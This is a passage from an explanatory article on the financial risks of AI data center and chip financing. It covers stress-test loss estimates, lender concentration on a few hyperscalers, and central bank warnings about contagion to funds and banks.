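| Hyperscaler bonds | $520 billion | Lower bond prices as spreads widen |
| Project and data center loans | $250 billion | A weaker tenant, or a loan that the borrower can't refinance |
| Private credit | $200 billion | Varies from loan to loan |
| Infrastructure and asset-backed securities | $60 billion | A lower value for the collateral |
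| Loans against chips and similar assets | $35 billion | A lower value for the chips |

The amounts add up to $1.065 trillion, so the losses would be about 6 to 13 percent of the total. That average is misleading because Hepp expects strong companies' bonds to fall in price rather than default. If all the losses came from the other $545 billion, the lenders owed that money would lose 11 to 26 percent of it.

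The $200 billion of private credit is Hepp's own estimate. He calls the assumed fall in share prices an "illustrative stress calibration" and says it is not a forecast. His model produced the loss range of $60 billion to $140 billion, and he doesn't say how likely losses of that size are.

Hepp's figure for chip loans already looks too low. CoreWeave alone arranged $18.6 billion of such loans in 2026, and the SPV that buys Anthropic's chips can borrow $34.5 billion. He also leaves out supplier guarantees, which he considers impossible to measure reliably, and leases that the hyperscalers have signed but not begun. If the riskiest debt has grown since he made his estimates, the same slump would now cost lenders more.

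Companies that supply the AI boom lost $4.2 trillion of market value between June and mid-November, according to Schmedders, or 30 to 42 percent of the loss that Hepp assumes in the stress test. CoreWeave and Applied Digital could still sell new debt in December. This supports Hepp's view that lenders can withstand a large fall in share prices, but it doesn't show what would happen if tenants stopped paying.

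### How a fall in value becomes a loss

Some lenders would react quickly to a slump. Suppose an investor borrows $40 million against AI shares worth $100 million, under an agreement that limits the loan to half the shares' value. If the shares fall to $60 million, the limit falls to $30 million and the investor has to repay $10 million. An investor without the cash may have to sell shares, which pushes the price down further.

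Loans against chips can work in a similar way. If a lender agrees to lend up to 80 percent of the chips' value and that value drops from $100 million to $70 million, the loan limit drops from $80 million to $56 million. Depending on the contract, the borrower may have to repay the difference or may only lose the right to borrow more.

A project loan usually reacts more slowly because its lender is repaid from rent. Problems arise if the tenant's finances weaken, the borrower breaches a loan term, or the loan matures when nobody wants to refinance it.

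Hepp expects private credit funds and specialized AI infrastructure funds to take the first permanent losses. Most of those losses would pass to the pension plans and endowments that invest in the funds. Insurers owned by private equity firms would also lose money, as would some individual investors in business development companies, funds that lend to private businesses. Banks and traditional insurers would lose less because they mostly hold senior debt.

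For instance, a data center might cost $1 billion, with $200 million from its owners, $200 million from a private credit fund and a $600 million senior loan from a bank. If it sold for $650 million after a default, the owners would lose everything and the fund would lose $150 million. The bank would get all its money back. It would lose money only if the sale brought in less than $600 million.

### Different deals, the same customer

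Diversification protects investors less than it seems to when several of their investments rely on the same company. Schmedders argues that many AI deals depend on a handful of technology giants, and that a cut in those giants' spending alone could force investors to mark down several deals at once.

Schmedders's main example is Meta. S&P's negative outlook on the company extended to Beignet and Sopaipilla, the SPVs behind Hyperion and the El Paso campus, even though the two campuses have different majority owners. Together, the SPVs raised about $39.8 billion. If their bonds lost 5 percent of their value (an invented figure), investors would have a paper loss of about $2 billion, even if Meta had made every payment.

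S&P may never lower the rating, but the example shows that one decision about one company can affect several bonds at once. Anyone who also owned Meta's ordinary bonds was exposed to the company a third time.

Ordinary savers had some exposure to CoreWeave, as did the investment firms that lent to it in 2024. Fidelity's convertible securities fund held CoreWeave bonds with a face value of about $40 million in August 2026, or more than 1.6 percent of its portfolio. All these lenders relied largely on Microsoft, CoreWeave's biggest customer.

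A small holding like Fidelity's would do little harm by itself, but large investors can face a bigger problem. In April 2026, Pimco added $10 billion of debt for an Oracle data center to its Hyperion bonds. Schmedders reports that by late October Pimco had sold about half of each holding, at a profit and before prices fell. It could do so because other investors still wanted to buy. If they had all been trying to sell debt tied to the same few companies, Pimco might have had to accept much lower prices.

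Schmedders's argument is weaker for a spending cut than for a default. If Meta announced that it would build fewer data centers, it would still owe rent at Hyperion until a lease came up for renewal. It would also have more cash to repay its bonds and fewer new ones to sell, which might raise the prices of its existing bonds. Investors seemed to reason this way on November 4, when hyperscaler shares rose partly because a slower buildout would save cash.

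If spending were cut, developers looking for their next tenant would probably suffer first. Neoclouds would follow as their contracts expired, since the customers behind CoreWeave's August loan have signed for an average of only three years. Hyperion's bondholders have a guarantee and would be among the last to lose money. Lenders could still become unwilling to refinance weak borrowers, as Schmedders fears, but the cut wouldn't hurt every AI investment at once.

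A single contract can also support several investments, because long-term commitments "can function as quasi-credit" (Hepp, *The AI Infrastructure Debt Complex*). One contract with Microsoft could support CoreWeave's share price, its chip loans and its landlord's bonds. If investors stopped trusting that contract, they would have reason to mark down all three.

### The European Central Bank's warning

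The European Central Bank said in November that share prices depended on "very ambitious earnings expectations" for AI companies, which were also taking on more debt. It considered some investment funds and other nonbank lenders the most vulnerable. Banks did not have large direct exposures to AI, but they could lose money through their close links with those funds.

A bank might, for example, lend $300 million to a private credit fund that owns $1 billion of data center loans. Those loans would have to lose 70 percent of their value before the bank lost anything. But the bank could become nervous much earlier and refuse to renew its loan, and the fund would then have to raise $300 million by selling assets or calling in money from its investors.

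The central bank called AI financing opaque because companies own stakes in one another and promise to buy from and lend to one another. It worried that disappointing news about the use of AI, such as competition from cheaper models, could make prices fall suddenly, according to The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026).

European investors own many shares in US technology companies and have also bought bonds that these companies issued in euros to pay for AI infrastructure. Xinhua's *ECB warns of looming risks from AI valuations, sovereigns, geopolitics* (2026) describes these bonds as a direct exposure to an "abrupt repricing". Colliander (2026) explains in *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk* that a fall in technology shares could now spread to credit markets and funds because so much of the buildout relies on loans and bonds.

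These are warnings about what could happen. The same review says euro area banks are well placed to absorb shocks, with plenty of capital, cash and profit.

### The Bank of England's $4 trillion

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report*, published on November 26, 2026, found that the financing of AI had become "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and that this made trouble more likely to spread from one part of the financial system to another.

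It estimates that the hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceed $4 trillion. This is almost four times Hepp's total, mainly because the two figures measure different things. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) points out that the $4 trillion figure includes leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities as well as debt, and is not an estimate of losses.

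Adding the two totals would count some money twice. If a hyperscaler promises $1 billion of rent and a developer borrows $700 million against it, less than $1.7 billion is at risk, because the developer repays the debt from the rent.

AI shares swung sharply in the autumn, and some hedge funds made the moves larger by selling to reduce their borrowing. Other markets were not much affected, and the UK financial system held up well. The Bank of England warned that in a more severe fall, investors with large losses on shares might also have to sell government bonds. Those sales could cause losses for people who had never lent to an AI company.

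Tobias Adrian, who heads the International Monetary Fund's work on capital markets, raised a similar concern in the summer. "There's leverage by the borrowers and there's leverage by the investors," he said, according to ChannelNews' *AI boom sparks warning from top economists as financial risks mount*. If a fund buys $100 million of data center debt, half of it with borrowed money, a 20 percent fall in the debt's value costs the fund $20 million, or 40 percent of its own money. Hepp's totals include what AI companies and their projects owe, but not what investors borrowed to buy that debt.

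### Why the losses might stay contained

The largest tenants could survive a very bad year. Allianz's *The (A)iceberg beneath tech debt* tested how a group of big technology companies would fare if their shares fell 10 percent, volatility rose sharply and their debt grew by 50 percent. In the insurer's model, their spreads widened by only about 20 basis points. Counting their leases as debt added about 10 basis points on average, although the effect varied widely between companies.

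An extra 20 basis points on $420 billion of new bonds would cost the hyperscalers a combined $840 million a year, which they can easily afford. Their spreads widened by about 50 basis points in 2026, more than Allianz's model gives for a severe shock, so some of the increase probably reflects the large supply of bonds rather than fear of default. A 10 percent fall in share prices is also a mild test. Allianz considers default remote but doubts that spreads fully compensate investors for the risk of larger price falls.

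The banks' senior position is a second protection. In 2008, heavily indebted banks took many of the losses and had to cut lending to everyone. In Hepp's stress test, most permanent losses fall on funds whose investors can lose money without causing a bank to fail. Pensioners might receive less, but businesses with no connection to AI could still get loans.

The lenders also have little short-term funding of their own. A fund whose investors have committed their money for ten years can wait for a struggling data center to find a new tenant, while a bank that relies on overnight loans can fail within days if its creditors panic. Slok (2026) considers the long-term money from pension funds and insurers behind the AI buildout more stable than the stock market funding and short-term bank credit that largely financed the technology bubble of the late 1990s. Slok is chief economist at Apollo, which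 earns fees from investing pension and insurance money in AI debt, but Hepp reaches a similar conclusion.

Earlier in 2026, the European Central Bank also distinguished private credit from subprime mortgages, the risky home loans at the center of the 2008 crisis. Private credit funds have little debt, and most of their funding is long-term, according to Ara's *The ECB warns of the AI bubble*. Subprime mortgages were worth 10.9 percent of US GDP in 2006, and private credit of all kinds is about half as large relative to the economy. Hepp estimates that only about an eighth of that credit has gone to AI infrastructure.

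This protection has gaps. Some funds let investors withdraw money at regular intervals, and the European Central Bank has warned that withdrawals could leave investment funds short of cash. Borrowers may also need new money long before their lenders do. A neocloud with a one-year bank loan due next month must repay or refinance it, even if a pension fund can hold its other debt for ten years.

Hepp therefore expects any serious trouble to appear gradually, as failed refinancings, delayed projects, lower valuations and private restructurings. Private lenders can postpone a default by giving a borrower more time. Nebius has to repay or refinance its $3.5 billion Citigroup loan by October 2027, and the terms it gets will be known well before most private funds report their losses.
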